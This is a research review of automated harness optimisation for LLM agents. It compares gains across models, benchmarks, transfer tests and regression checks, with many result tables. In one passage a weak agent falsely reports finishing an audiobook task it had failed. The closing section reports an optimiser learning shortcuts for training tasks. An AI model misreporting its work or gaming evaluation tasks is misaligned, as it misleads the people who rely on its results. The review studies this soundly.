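On the questions HotpotQA labels hard, optimisation raised Qwen3-8B's average score but barely changed its coverage, the share of questions it solved at least once in 128 attempts. Coverage was 70.7% with the starting harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% with the two optimised harnesses. The percentages suggest a set of 41 hard questions, in which case the difference is at most one question. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, solved 78.0% with the same starting harness.

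Choosing a different harness would not have closed this gap. Kim and colleagues tested all 40 harnesses from one optimisation run, and every one scored below the larger model on hard questions at every number of attempts. The harness with the best average score on hard questions did not have the best coverage.

They then gave the optimiser a set of tasks weighted towards hard questions. The average score on hard test questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%. Coverage stayed at 73.2%, so the agent solved the same number of questions but did so more reliably.

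Tight limits on each attempt don't seem to explain this. In another comparison, Kim and colleagues raised the limits from 4 model calls and 2 searches to 12 of each, and allowed 20 passages per search instead of 7. Average coverage over all HotpotQA questions was 87.2% with the looser limits and 87.8% with the tighter ones.

These results could reflect a ceiling in the target model, but they could also reflect how the optimiser selects edits. An edit that raises success on a task from 0% to 5% adds very little to the average score, and an optimiser that runs each task once or twice will usually miss the improvement. An edit that raises success from 40% to 90% adds ten times as much. An optimiser that keeps the harness with the best average therefore tends to favour reliability, even when other edits would let the agent solve new tasks.

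### Agents of middling reliability

If optimisation mostly improves reliability, the weakest agents may not be the ones with the most to gain. Suppose an edit triples the odds of success on each task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 14% | +9 |
| 20% | 43% | +23 |
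| 50% | 75% | +25 |
| 80% | 92% | +12 |
| 95% | 98% | +3 |

The gain is small for the weakest and strongest agents and largest for those in between. The earlier model of fixes and breaks predicted the largest gain for the weakest agents because it used a single fix rate for all failures. In this model, a task that the agent never solves before optimisation stays unsolved afterwards.

Some optimisers also have more to learn from agents that succeed about half the time. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent three times on each task and derives edits from pairs of successful and failed attempts. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 3p(1 − p). That is 75% when p is 50%, but only 27% when p is 10% or 90%.

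The classification results fit this pattern. On the tasks that the starting harness solved at least once, it succeeded in 22% of attempts on USPTO, 36% on LawBench and 86% on Symptom2Disease. Optimisation raised these rates by about 11, 39 and 2 points, respectively. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures are new calculations from the published results and the three datasets differ in many other ways.

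The command-line results point the same way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained more than GPT-6-sol (7.3 points against 5.3) and had more tasks with mixed results (34 against 20). It also started with a higher average score, so a prediction based on starting score alone would have ranked their gains the other way round. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* reports a similar pattern in software repair, where a mid-strength model gained 19.3 points, a weaker one 4.4 and a stronger one 2.6. But both comparisons involve different models, which may differ in how well they use an improved harness.

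Before optimising an agent, a developer can estimate how much it could gain from better reliability by running it several times on each task and subtracting pass@1 from pass@k. For the starting harness on LawBench, the difference at 64 attempts was 34 points. On USPTO it was 22 points, but optimisation gained only 3.4 points, so the estimate doesn't predict how much an optimiser will improve the agent.

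Kim and colleagues used one starting harness for each group of tasks, and Wang, Shi and colleagues always began with Terminus-2. Xia and colleagues varied the starting harness, comparing two for each combination of three models and two benchmarks, but their results show no clear pattern. The harness with the lower starting score gained more in three of the six pairs. The largest gain, 7.9 points, came from the lowest starting score, 55.8%, but the second largest, 5.6 points, came from the highest, 89.9%. No harness started below 55%, so these results can't show how a weak harness would compare with a middling one.

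The idea that a moderately reliable harness gains most from optimisation is therefore still an inference. It also applies only to agents that already have the tools they need, since an optimiser can turn a stub that solves nothing into a working agent. An experimenter could test the idea by running Pawn and Knight many times on each GAIA question, before and after optimisation, and measuring how much of each agent's improvement comes from questions it already answered correctly some of the time.

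## Does a stronger underlying model leave less to gain, or more?

With the model fixed, a better starting harness always leaves less headroom. A stronger model usually starts with a higher score too, but a good harness can probably take it further, so it may have more or less headroom than a weaker model. In experiments that compare models, very weak models often gain little, and strong ones gain little on tasks they already do well. Between these extremes, the gain depends on the task and on how well the starting harness suits the model.

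### Three small models on seven tasks

Yang and colleagues ran their study of seven business tasks mainly to find out whether cheap models could replace an expensive one in routine office work if they had better harnesses. All three of their small, open-weight models started from a generic harness. The optimiser used Gemini 3.1 Pro and could spend $20 per run, including the cost of running the target agent. Each combination of model and task had three runs, and the harness with the best validation score went on to the held-out examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after optimisation:

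| Task | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, not optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance auditing | 91.7 → 95.7 | 23.7 → 73.7 | 0.2 → 63.3 | 96.5 |
| Budget approval | 75.0 → 98.3 | 61.0 → 79.3 | 28.8 → 53.7 | 97.3 |
| Stock alerts | 5.0 → 58.9 | 9.4 → 96.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 86.7 |
| Anomaly detection | 5.0 → 99.4 | 1.1 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 98.9 |
| Writing website tests | 9.9 → 98.1 | 31.4 → 93.6 | 0.4 → 22.3 | 85.7 |
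| Website management | 1.1 → 45.6 | 1.1 → 24.4 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 76.7 |
| Code refactoring | 32.2 → 65.0 | 60.6 → 62.2 | 31.7 → 30.0 | 86.1 |
| Average | 31.4 → 80.2 | 26.9 → 74.8 | 9.5 → 25.0 | 89.7 |

Ministral, the weakest model, had the most failures to fix but gained only 15.5 points on average, compared with 48.8 for Gemma and 47.9 for Qwen. Optimisation removed 71% of Gemma's failures, 66% of Qwen's and 17% of Ministral's.

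On anomaly detection, all three models started at 5% or below, but two finished above 90% and the third, Ministral, stayed at zero. The starting scores were too close to explain the difference. Gemma could do the task once the optimiser had written a new database tool that returned less clutter, cut the number of available tools from more than 40 to seven, and explained the database's table-naming scheme in the prompt. Ministral failed with every harness the optimiser submitted. Yang and colleagues think some tasks need abilities that a harness can't supply, such as keeping track of a long context for the stock alerts or understanding a web page well enough to write tests for it.

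In this table, the ceiling also limited what Gemma could gain on attendance auditing. It started at 91.7%, so it could gain 8.3 points at most. It gained 4.0, while Ministral gained 63.1. Ministral also gained slightly more than the other two on budget approval. Both tasks follow similar steps each time, so a harness can specify much of the work in advance. Gemma's harness for budget approval, for example, contains a fixed plan and a check that stops the agent from sending the same message twice. On the other five tasks, Ministral gained least. A weak model may therefore gain a lot when the harness can take over most of the task, but little or nothing otherwise.

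Yang and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro only with the generic harness, so they didn't measure how much it would have gained from optimisation. But it already averaged 89.7%, so it could have gained at most 10.3 points, less than even Ministral gained. On these tasks, lift has to shrink as the starting score approaches 100%, however good the optimiser is. The choice of tasks contributes to this, since for website management Yang and colleagues kept only examples that a frontier model could solve.

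Their conclusion that stronger models benefit more thus applies to small models, and is based on three, each from a different developer. The two stronger models gained almost the same amount, so the trend depends mostly on the result for Ministral, the weakest.

### Writing useful edits and benefiting from them

When the same model is both optimiser and target model and the score barely moves, the model may have written poor edits or failed to use good ones. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* separates these two abilities by varying the optimiser and the target model independently.

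A target model's gain from an optimiser is its score while the optimiser improves its harness, minus its score with the starting harness. An optimiser's "harness-updating" ability is the average gain it produces across three target models. A target model's "harness-benefit" is its largest gain from any of three optimisers.

The experiments use Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B both as the optimiser and as the agent's underlying model. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B is used only as an optimiser. The tasks are 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, 500 tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, and the 86 tasks of SkillsBench, which range from data analysis to audio production. The optimiser mostly writes skills, which are written procedures that the agent can load when needed. On MCP-Atlas it can also edit the prompt and the agent's memory, but it can't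 change the tools on any benchmark.

The agent works through the tasks in batches, and the optimiser edits the harness after each batch. Each task is scored once, with the harness the agent had at the time, so edits informed by a task can't raise the score on that task. But the overall score includes early tasks, which the agent attempted when the harness had few or no edits, so it probably understates how good the final harness is.

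The choice of optimiser made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst of the seven optimisers differed by at most 3.1 points, and no optimiser was best on every benchmark. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench and last on MCP-Atlas. On SkillsBench, the small Qwen3.5-9B came first with a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus. In one data-processing task, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus wrote skills with the same five steps, and either skill raised the target agent's score from 0.67 to 1.

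The choice of target model mattered much more. With Opus as the optimiser, Qwen3-235B gained 17.3 points on SWE-bench, Sonnet 2.8 and Opus itself 2.2. The next table shows each target model's score in per cent with the starting harness and with its best optimiser. The gain in brackets is its harness-benefit:

| Target model | SWE-bench | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 (+4.4) | 3.6 → 4.6 (+1.0) | 0.0 → 5.8 (+5.8) |
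| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 (+19.3) | 25.0 → 29.3 (+4.3) | 4.7 → 5.8 (+1.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 (+15.8) | 28.0 → 35.0 (+7.0) | 0.0 → 7.0 (+7.0) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 (+2.4) | 42.4 → 46.0 (+3.6) | 5.8 → 20.9 (+15.1) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 (+2.8) | 54.0 → 57.2 (+3.2) | 24.4 → 27.9 (+3.5) |
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 (+2.6) | 61.0 → 64.6 (+3.6) | 25.6 → 31.4 (+5.8) |

The paper concludes that the gain from optimisation rises and then falls as the underlying model gets stronger, with SkillsBench as a noisier exception. Each gain in the table is the best from three optimisers, which favours models whose results vary a lot. Averaging over the three optimisers instead lowers the gains but doesn't change which model gains most on each benchmark. Those largest average gains are 17.9 points on SWE-bench, 4.0 on MCP-Atlas and 12.4 on SkillsBench.

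### Skills that weak models don't use

The paper attributes the strong models' low gains to a ceiling effect. On SkillsBench, it finds that weak models gain little because they often fail to load a skill, and often fail to follow the ones they do load.

| Target model | Attempts in which it loaded a skill | Share of those in which it followed the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% |
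| Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% |
| Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% |

In one task, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the request to load it in the same message as its analysis and plan. The benchmark accepts only one item per message and rejected the request, so the agent worked without the skill. In another task, the agent had to turn an essay into an audiobook and loaded a skill that listed several speech programs to try in order. The first step failed because of a missing file. The agent never tried the alternatives and eventually reported that it had finished, though it had not produced a valid recording.

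Weak models also follow instructions less closely as they work. A language model graded the transcripts from 0 to 1 on how well each model followed the skill. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end of the task. GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and Opus's only from 0.89 to 0.80.

These failures don't match the gains on SkillsBench, the benchmark where the paper measured them, though they are a plausible reason for low gains. Qwen3-32B rarely loaded a skill and rarely followed one, yet it gained as much as Opus (5.8 points). Qwen3-235B loaded skills almost every time but gained only 1.1 points, which is a single task. The clearest shortfall for a weak model is on SWE-bench, where the paper doesn't report how often models loaded or followed skills.

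Edits that work even when the model doesn't follow instructions may help weak models more. For example, a harness can automatically block a repeated message. The optimisers in this study couldn't write such controls. In Yang and colleagues' study, where they could, Ministral still gained nothing on three of the seven tasks and lost 1.7 points on a fourth.

### When the starting harness suits some models better

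A low starting score may also mean that a fairly capable model works badly with a particular harness. *Self-Harness* provides an example. It describes a method in which each model optimises its own harness. The model's failures are first sorted by cause, and the model then proposes several small edits. An edit survives only if it improves the score on at least one of two sets of tasks without lowering the other. Three models started from the same kind of minimal harness, with a short prompt and basic file and shell tools:

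| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-35B | MiniMax M2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 18.0 → 36.7 (+18.7) | 42.2 → 53.9 (+11.7) | 46.1 → 57.0 (+10.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19.5 → 41.5 (+22.0) | 46.0 → 52.5 (+6.5) | 52.0 → 55.5 (+3.5) |
| AppWorld | 22.5 → 52.2 (+29.7) | 48.6 → 58.9 (+10.3) | 44.4 → 85.0 (+40.6) |

These scores cover both sets of tasks, and both sets were used to decide which edits to keep, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. Each model was also its own optimiser, so one model could gain more than another by writing better edits or by using them better.

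On the first two benchmarks, the model with the lowest starting score gained the most. On AppWorld, GLM-5 started slightly behind MiniMax, gained four times as much and finished 26 points ahead. The edits that were kept on AppWorld mainly made agents retrieve all the relevant data from the apps and report completion correctly. GLM-5 seems to have been capable of much more than its starting score suggested.

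Qwen's low score on SWE-bench also reflects the harness more than the model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* lists scores for all three models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that lets the model run shell commands. Qwen scored 61.0% in that harness and GLM-5 scored 72.8%, a gap of 12 points. The gap was 32 points in the Self-Harness starting harness and 14 points after optimisation. The optimiser thus seems to have repaired a mismatch between model and harness that affected Qwen much more than GLM-5.

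The same paper also applied the Self-Harness method to Qwen, starting from mini-SWE-agent. The score rose from 61.0% to 65.2%, a gain of 4.2 points. The gain from the weaker starting harness was 22.0 points, about five times as large, but that harness still scored only 41.5% after optimisation, far below unoptimised mini-SWE-agent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training tasks and different numbers of test tasks (500 and 100), though the model and method were the same.

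### Improving the harness and the model in turn

Training a model further is the cleanest way to vary its strength, because the developer, architecture and original training stay the same. Self-HPO, the method in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, alternates between editing the model's harness and training the model. First the model proposes six changes to its own harness, one after another, and keeps the best harness. Reinforcement learning then updates the model's weights while it works in that harness. Tasks the model never solved during training become the search tasks for the next round of harness edits.

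After two rounds, the researchers combined the different versions of the harness and the model and tested them on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Original model | After first training | After second training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 61.0 | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| First optimised harness | 64.3 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Second optimised harness | 64.5 | 68.6 | 69.5 |

The second harness alone added 3.5 points to the original score. After the second round of training, the model scored 3.4 points above the original when tested in the original harness. Together, the new harness and the training added 8.5 points, 1.6 more than the sum of the separate gains. The harness therefore added 5.1 points for the fully trained model, compared with 3.5 for the original model. The trained model gained more despite starting higher, so a higher starting score does not always leave less to gain.

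The excess of 1.6 points is about as large as the variation between evaluation runs, where standard deviations are mostly between 0.5 and 1.6 points. But the other combinations show the same pattern, with both optimised harnesses adding more to each trained model than to the original one.

However, the trained model may have gained more because it had practised with the optimised harnesses, not because it was stronger in general. After the first round of training, it had improved by 3.5 points in the harness it trained in but by only 0.7 in the original one. Another copy of the model, trained only in the original harness, reached 67.5% there, three points more than the Self-HPO model. So Self-HPO partly taught the model to use its particular harness. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* found that weak models lack this ability, and the Self-HPO result suggests that training can supply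 it.

The experiment also qualifies the finding that all optimisers are about equally good. With the weights fixed, harness edits by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the original model's score from 61.0% to 69.1%, while the model's own edits raised it only to 65.2%. The optimiser in this experiment could change the code that controls the agent's run, which may be harder to write than a procedure.

### Giving an optimised harness another model

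Developers often replace an agent's model when a better one comes out. If optimisation mostly made up for the old model's weaknesses, a stronger model should gain less from the same harness, whereas the gain should carry over if optimisation mostly added things that any model can use.

For *VeRO*, Ursekar and colleagues took the best harnesses from runs with GPT-4.1 mini and tested them with other models. The table shows the lift, in points, from harnesses that an optimiser based on Claude Sonnet had produced:

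| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 mini (used in optimisation) | GPT-4.1 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench Retail | +34 | +24 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 +22 |
| GAIA | +13 | +7 | Qwen3-4B +8, Qwen3-30B +5, Gemini 2.5 Flash −6 |
| SimpleQA | +11 | +2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash 0 |
| GPQA | +5 | +2 | Qwen3-30B +4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −5, Qwen3-4B −7 |

On TAU-Bench Retail, the customer-service benchmark, about two thirds of GPT-4.1 mini's gain carried over to the stronger models. With the optimised harness, GPT-4.1 mini rose from 38% to 72%, GPT-4.1 from 55% to about 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 59% to about 80%. Although the stronger models started far ahead, they still had room to gain at least 22 points, and did so without any further optimisation.

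The opposite happened on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 scored 74% with the starting harness, already more than GPT-4.1 mini's 72% after optimisation, and the optimised harness added only two points. GPT-4.1 may not have needed the help that the optimised harness provided.

The gains in the first column are also the best of three runs, so luck probably inflates them, and some would have shrunk in a new test with GPT-4.1 mini itself. The changes on GAIA are also hard to interpret because, with 87 questions, a difference of six or seven points can easily arise by chance.

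The larger test in *HarnessOpt-Bench* doesn't pick out the best runs. Ursekar and colleagues took all 180 harnesses from their main experiment and ran each with two models that had played no part in the optimisation. The averages below are new calculations from the published normalised gains:

| Task | Model used in optimisation | First new model | Second new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0.47 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.04 | Grok Build 0.1: 0.24 |
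| BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0.30 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.10 | Grok Build 0.1: 0.01 |
| Terminal-Bench | Grok Build 0.1: 0.13 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.02 | GPT-OSS-120B: 0.03 |

Most of the gain disappeared, and no single ranking of the models explains how much each one kept. Grok kept more of the gain than GPT-5.4 mini on OfficeQA (half versus less than a tenth) but less on BrowseComp-Plus (almost none versus a third). How well a harness suits a model on a particular task seems to matter more here than the model's overall strength.

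Some of the losses have trivial causes. In 24 of 356 evaluations, the new model's interface rejected the harness's requests, for example because they contained a setting it didn't support, so the run scored zero. Some edits also fix faults that only one model has. Yang and colleagues found that Ministral had trouble with file-editing tools, while Qwen3-Coder sometimes wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. A harness edit that works around the first fault doesn't fix the second.

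The pattern was different on GAIA, where the starting harness was a stub that scored zero with every model. Almost all the harnesses that Claude and Kimi optimisers wrote for GPT-5.4 mini scored higher with the new models than with GPT-5.4 mini itself. A complete working agent helps any model, whereas a refinement may help only the model whose failures prompted it.

The score after transfer is only a lower limit on what a new model could reach with a harness optimised for it. Ursekar and colleagues point out that an optimiser might have taken a different path with another target model. Low transfer therefore doesn't mean that the new model has little to gain.

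### Does the gain rise and then fall?

Gains would plausibly peak with medium-strength models if models become able to use a better harness before they stop needing one. Suppose the best harness could raise a weak model's score from 5% to 15%, a medium model's from 25% to 75%, and a strong model's from 80% to 92%. An optimiser that achieved half of each possible improvement would gain 5, 25 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

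The SWE-bench results in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* have this shape, and the differences are too large to be luck. Qwen3-235B gained about 15 points more than Qwen3-32B and 17 more than Opus, while each gain has a standard error of about three points at most, even if we treat the scores before and after as independent. But none of the six models started between 26% and 66%, so the peak could be anywhere from about 20% to well above 50%. In *Self-Harness*, models that started at 46% and 52% on the same benchmark gained little, which suggests the peak is below those scores. However, those models started with a different harness and optimised themselves.

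On MCP-Atlas, the evidence that the strongest model gains less is weak. GPT-OSS-120B gained 7.0 points and Opus 3.6, a difference that chance could explain. Opus also had far fewer failures left to fix, and the gains were similar as a share of each model's failures, at 9.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 9.2% for Opus. On SWE-bench, that share does fall, from 24% for Qwen3-235B to 10% for Opus, although a best possible score below 100% could explain some of the drop.

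A similar curve appears within a single model. Self-HPO grouped tasks by how often the original agent had solved them in eight attempts. After optimisation and training, the success rate rose by 6 points on tasks the agent had never solved, by 17 on those it had solved up to half the time, and by 13 on those it had solved more often but not always. The rate fell by 2 points on tasks it had always solved. Luck in the original eight attempts exaggerates both the rise on the never-solved tasks and the fall on the always-solved ones, but it less easily explains the larger gains in between.

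The size of the gain may therefore depend less on a model's overall strength than on how hard the task is for that model. Haiku 4.5 solved 66% of the SWE-bench tasks before optimisation and gained only 2.4 points, the least of the six models. On SkillsBench it started at 6% and gained 15.1 points, the most of the six. A strong model that gains almost nothing on one benchmark may still gain a lot on a harder one.

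## Can a coding agent still improve a well-engineered agent?

A coding agent can sometimes improve a well-engineered agent, usually by a few points. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar and colleagues found gains close to zero from the strongest starting harnesses, but other researchers report gains of about 2 to 10 points over published agents, and larger ones on unfamiliar games. Some of these researchers measured gains on held-out tasks, and others on the tasks used for optimisation. Few repeated the optimisation to check that the gains recurred.

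### Three runs on Terminus-KIRA

Terminus-KIRA is an open-source agent for command-line work that KRAFTON AI and Ludo Robotics built with Terminal-Bench in mind. In *VeRO*, Ursekar and colleagues optimised it in three separate runs, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the optimiser and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model. In two runs, the optimiser looked up traces through special tools and could run the agent on a total of 89 tasks in one and 178 in the other. In the third, it read the traces as ordinary files and could again run the agent on 178 tasks. The unedited agent passed 27 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and the edited versions passed 30, 27 and 33.

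A type-checking bug crashed the harness on 11 tasks when Haiku returned a tool call as plain text instead of the expected structured object. In two of the three optimisation runs, the coding agent independently found the bug and added checks that eliminated all 11 crashes. But only three of the 11 tasks then passed in one run, and one in the other. On most of the rest, the Haiku agent now finished with a wrong result or ran out of time.

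That yield is less surprising given how often Haiku fails even when the agent doesn't crash. The agent passed 27 (35%) of the 78 tasks that did not trigger the bug. If the other 11 were of average difficulty, a perfect repair would have turned about four of them into passes.

The best run left the bug in place. Its optimiser cut the system prompt from seven lines to three, shortened the tool descriptions and lowered the limit on how much output each command could return. The conversation then outgrew the model's context window on 2 tasks, down from 13. The run with trace files reduced that number to 1 but passed no more tasks than the unedited agent. More of its attempts timed out (23 instead of 16), and more finished with a wrong result (35 instead of 21). It had looked promising during the search, when it passed 9 tasks in a subset of 20.

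### Tasks gained and lost

The net changes hide larger movements in both directions. The fix and break rates here are new calculations, as shares of the 62 tasks the unedited agent failed and the 27 it passed:

| Optimisation run | Passed after | Newly solved | Newly failed | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace tools, 89 attempts | 30 | 10 | 7 | 16% | 26% |
| Trace files, 178 attempts | 27 | 6 | 6 | 10% | 22% |
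| Trace tools, 178 attempts | 33 | 12 | 6 | 19% | 22% |

If no tasks had newly failed, the average gain would have been about nine tasks instead of three. At the average fix and break rates, the earlier formula gives no net gain for an agent that starts at about 39%. Terminus-KIRA started at 30%, so by this estimate it was already close to the point where edits stop raising the score.

But some of these changes would have happened without any edits, because an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next. Wang, Shi and colleagues' results for another terminal agent give a rough estimate of how many. Their unedited agent attempted each of 100 tasks four times and, depending on the model, had both successes and failures on 20 to 34 of them. Two attempts at such a task have different outcomes between half and two thirds of the time, so chance alone would change roughly 9 to 20 outcomes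 out of 89, compared with the 17, 12 and 18 that changed in the three runs on Terminus-KIRA.

The best result, 12 tasks gained and 6 lost, is weak evidence of improvement. If an edit had no effect, 18 changed outcomes would split at least that favourably about one time in eight, and picking the best of three runs makes such a split more likely. The starting score may also have been low by chance. Lee and colleagues cite a leaderboard score of 33.7% for the unedited Terminus-KIRA with Haiku 4.5, or 30 of 89 tasks, which matches the score of the first optimised version.

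Three tasks that the unedited agent had passed failed after every run. If each run had broken tasks independently at the average rate, there would be fewer than one such task on average. Ursekar and colleagues think these tasks are easily broken by the changes to prompts and output limits that optimisers tend to make. The unedited agent may also have passed some of them by luck.

Finally, there was no held-out set, since the same 89 tasks served both for optimisation and as the test.

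### Lifts over other published agents

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on held-out tasks. Its optimiser tests each harness on a small batch of training tasks, diagnoses the failures and writes a patch. If the patch raises the score on that batch, the optimiser tests it on a separate development set to check whether the improvement carries over to other tasks. It also records which tasks the patch fixed and which it broke, and uses this record to build the next harness.

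In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) required their optimiser to predict the effect of each edit. After the next round of tests, the system compared the predictions with the results and undid edits that had not worked. Lee and colleagues gave Meta-Harness the code, scores and traces of all earlier attempts and let it choose what to read.

The results with the closest bearing on strong agents are:

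| System and benchmark | Starting harness | Target model | Before and after | Lift (points) | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSaddler, GAIA2 | Benchmark's default agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 → 62.0 | +9.0 | Yes |
| AutoSaddler, SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.3 → 46.9 | +9.6 | Yes |
| AutoSaddler, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 → 50.0 | +10.0 | Yes |
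| Agentic Harness Engineering, Terminal-Bench 2 | One shell tool | GPT-5.4 | 69.7 → 77.0 | +7.3 | No |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2 | Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7 → 76.4 | +1.7 | No |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2 | Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7 → 37.6 | +3.9 | No |

(For Meta-Harness, the first score is that of Terminus-KIRA, the better of its two starting harnesses.)

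Each AutoSaddler result is the average of three test passes after one optimisation run. Lin and colleagues ran one campaign of ten rounds, with at least two attempts per task in each round, and reported the best version. Lee and colleagues reported one score per model for the harness their search found.

The starting harnesses differ a good deal in how much engineering they contain. Terminus-KIRA is the most clearly well-engineered, and it has the smallest gains. SWE-agent is an established agent for software repair, and Terminus 2 is one for terminal work. The default agent for GAIA2, a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone, is a general loop that alternates reasoning and tool calls.

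The starting agent in *Agentic Harness Engineering* scores high but has a crude harness that can only run shell commands. Lin and colleagues chose it so that every added component would have to be shown to help. Its 69.7% score comes mostly from the strength of GPT-5.4, so the 7.3-point gain shows that a high-scoring agent can still improve, but not that a well-engineered one can.

AutoSaddler's Terminal-Bench result comes closest to a held-out comparison with Terminus-KIRA, an agent that people tuned by hand. Terminus-KIRA scored 47.5% on the 40 test tasks, and the optimised Terminus 2 solved one more task. The optimiser never started from Terminus-KIRA, so we don't know whether it could have improved that agent. Optimisation raised Terminus 2's score by 10 points, which is four tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 237 test tasks from three repositories, the gain was 17.4 points on one repository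 but 5.5 and 2.4 on the other two.

Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same tasks because they considered Terminal-Bench too small and expensive to split. They checked the resulting code for task-specific text, which would catch a hard-coded answer but not a rule that happens to suit these 89 tasks. With Opus, the gain over Terminus-KIRA equals 1.5 tasks.

The text-classification experiment in Meta-Harness had a separate test, and one of its starting harnesses was ACE, a hand-designed system that builds up notes from experience. With GPT-OSS-120B as the target model, Meta-Harness beat ACE by an average of 7.7 points. The gain came from LawBench (+16.0) and Symptom2Disease (+9.0), while USPTO fell by 2.0. On nine datasets not used in the search, Meta-Harness beat ACE by an average of 2.9 points.

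A small gain may also shrink when the harness is used on other tasks. When Lin and colleagues moved their optimised harness to SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens. The same harness raised the Terminal-Bench scores of three models from other developers by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but it had been optimised on those tasks. Park and colleagues optimised AutoSaddler's GAIA2 harness with Opus 4.6, and it added 5.6 points when they replaced the model with Haiku 4.5.

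### Preventing regressions

Park and colleagues also ran their optimiser without the development set and the review of fixed and broken tasks. On GAIA2, the resulting agent scored 50.6%, 2.4 points below the starting agent. The two versions of the optimiser fixed a similar share of failures on the development set and differed mainly in how many successes they broke. The break rate tended to rise over the search without the development set and review, and to fall with them.

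The break rate jumped from 8% to 22% because of one edit by the unchecked optimiser. The edit added a tool for sending progress messages and a rule that redirected the agent to that tool whenever the agent tried to message the user. The agent used the ordinary message tool in many unrelated tasks, so the rule affected those too. An agent that starts at 53% would lose about seven points from such a rise. The full version of AutoSaddler tried a similarly broad rule early on, but its checks rejected the rule.

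Changes to code and tools also broke fewer tasks than changes to text. Patches that altered what the agent could do or how its loop ran had a fix rate of 55% and a break rate of 8%. Changes to prompts, tool descriptions and reminders had a fix rate of 58% and a break rate of 17%.

An optimiser is much better at predicting what its edits will fix than what they will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the optimiser fixed 34% of the tasks it expected to fix, about five times what random guesses would achieve. Only 12% of the tasks it considered at risk failed, and it had warned of 11% of the regressions, about twice the rate of random guesses. Traces of failed tasks show what went wrong, but reveal little about which habits the agent relies on in other tasks.

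Improvements can also interfere with each other. Lin and colleagues added each part of their final harness to the original agent separately. The new memory added 5.6 points, the tools 3.3 and the control code 2.2, while the new prompt lowered the score by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Several parts made the agent check its work before finishing, so the complete harness used up turns on repeated checks. On the hardest 30 tasks, the agent with only the new memory scored 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the complete harness. An addition that helps a simple agent may therefore help less, or do harm, if the agent already has a part that does the same job.

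### Harness edits or plain retries

An optimisation run consumes many attempts at the tasks, and a developer could spend those attempts on simply trying each task again. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues compared the two uses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. They used the optimiser from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the same one-tool starting harness, and a budget of five attempts per task. The scores below are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

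| Use of the budget | Final score, no access to tests | Solved at least once, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of one attempt | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Editing one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Editing a harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the starting harness scored about 68%. Even when the model had no access to tests and had to choose the best attempt itself, making five attempts scored almost five points higher than editing the shared harness. With tests, five attempts with the unedited harness solved more tasks than five attempts with successive versions of an edited harness.

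Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. On the test tasks, the edited harness scored 1.2 points higher with Opus, the same with GPT-5.4 and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini. The average change was zero. They conclude that the optimiser had mostly learned shortcuts for the training tasks.

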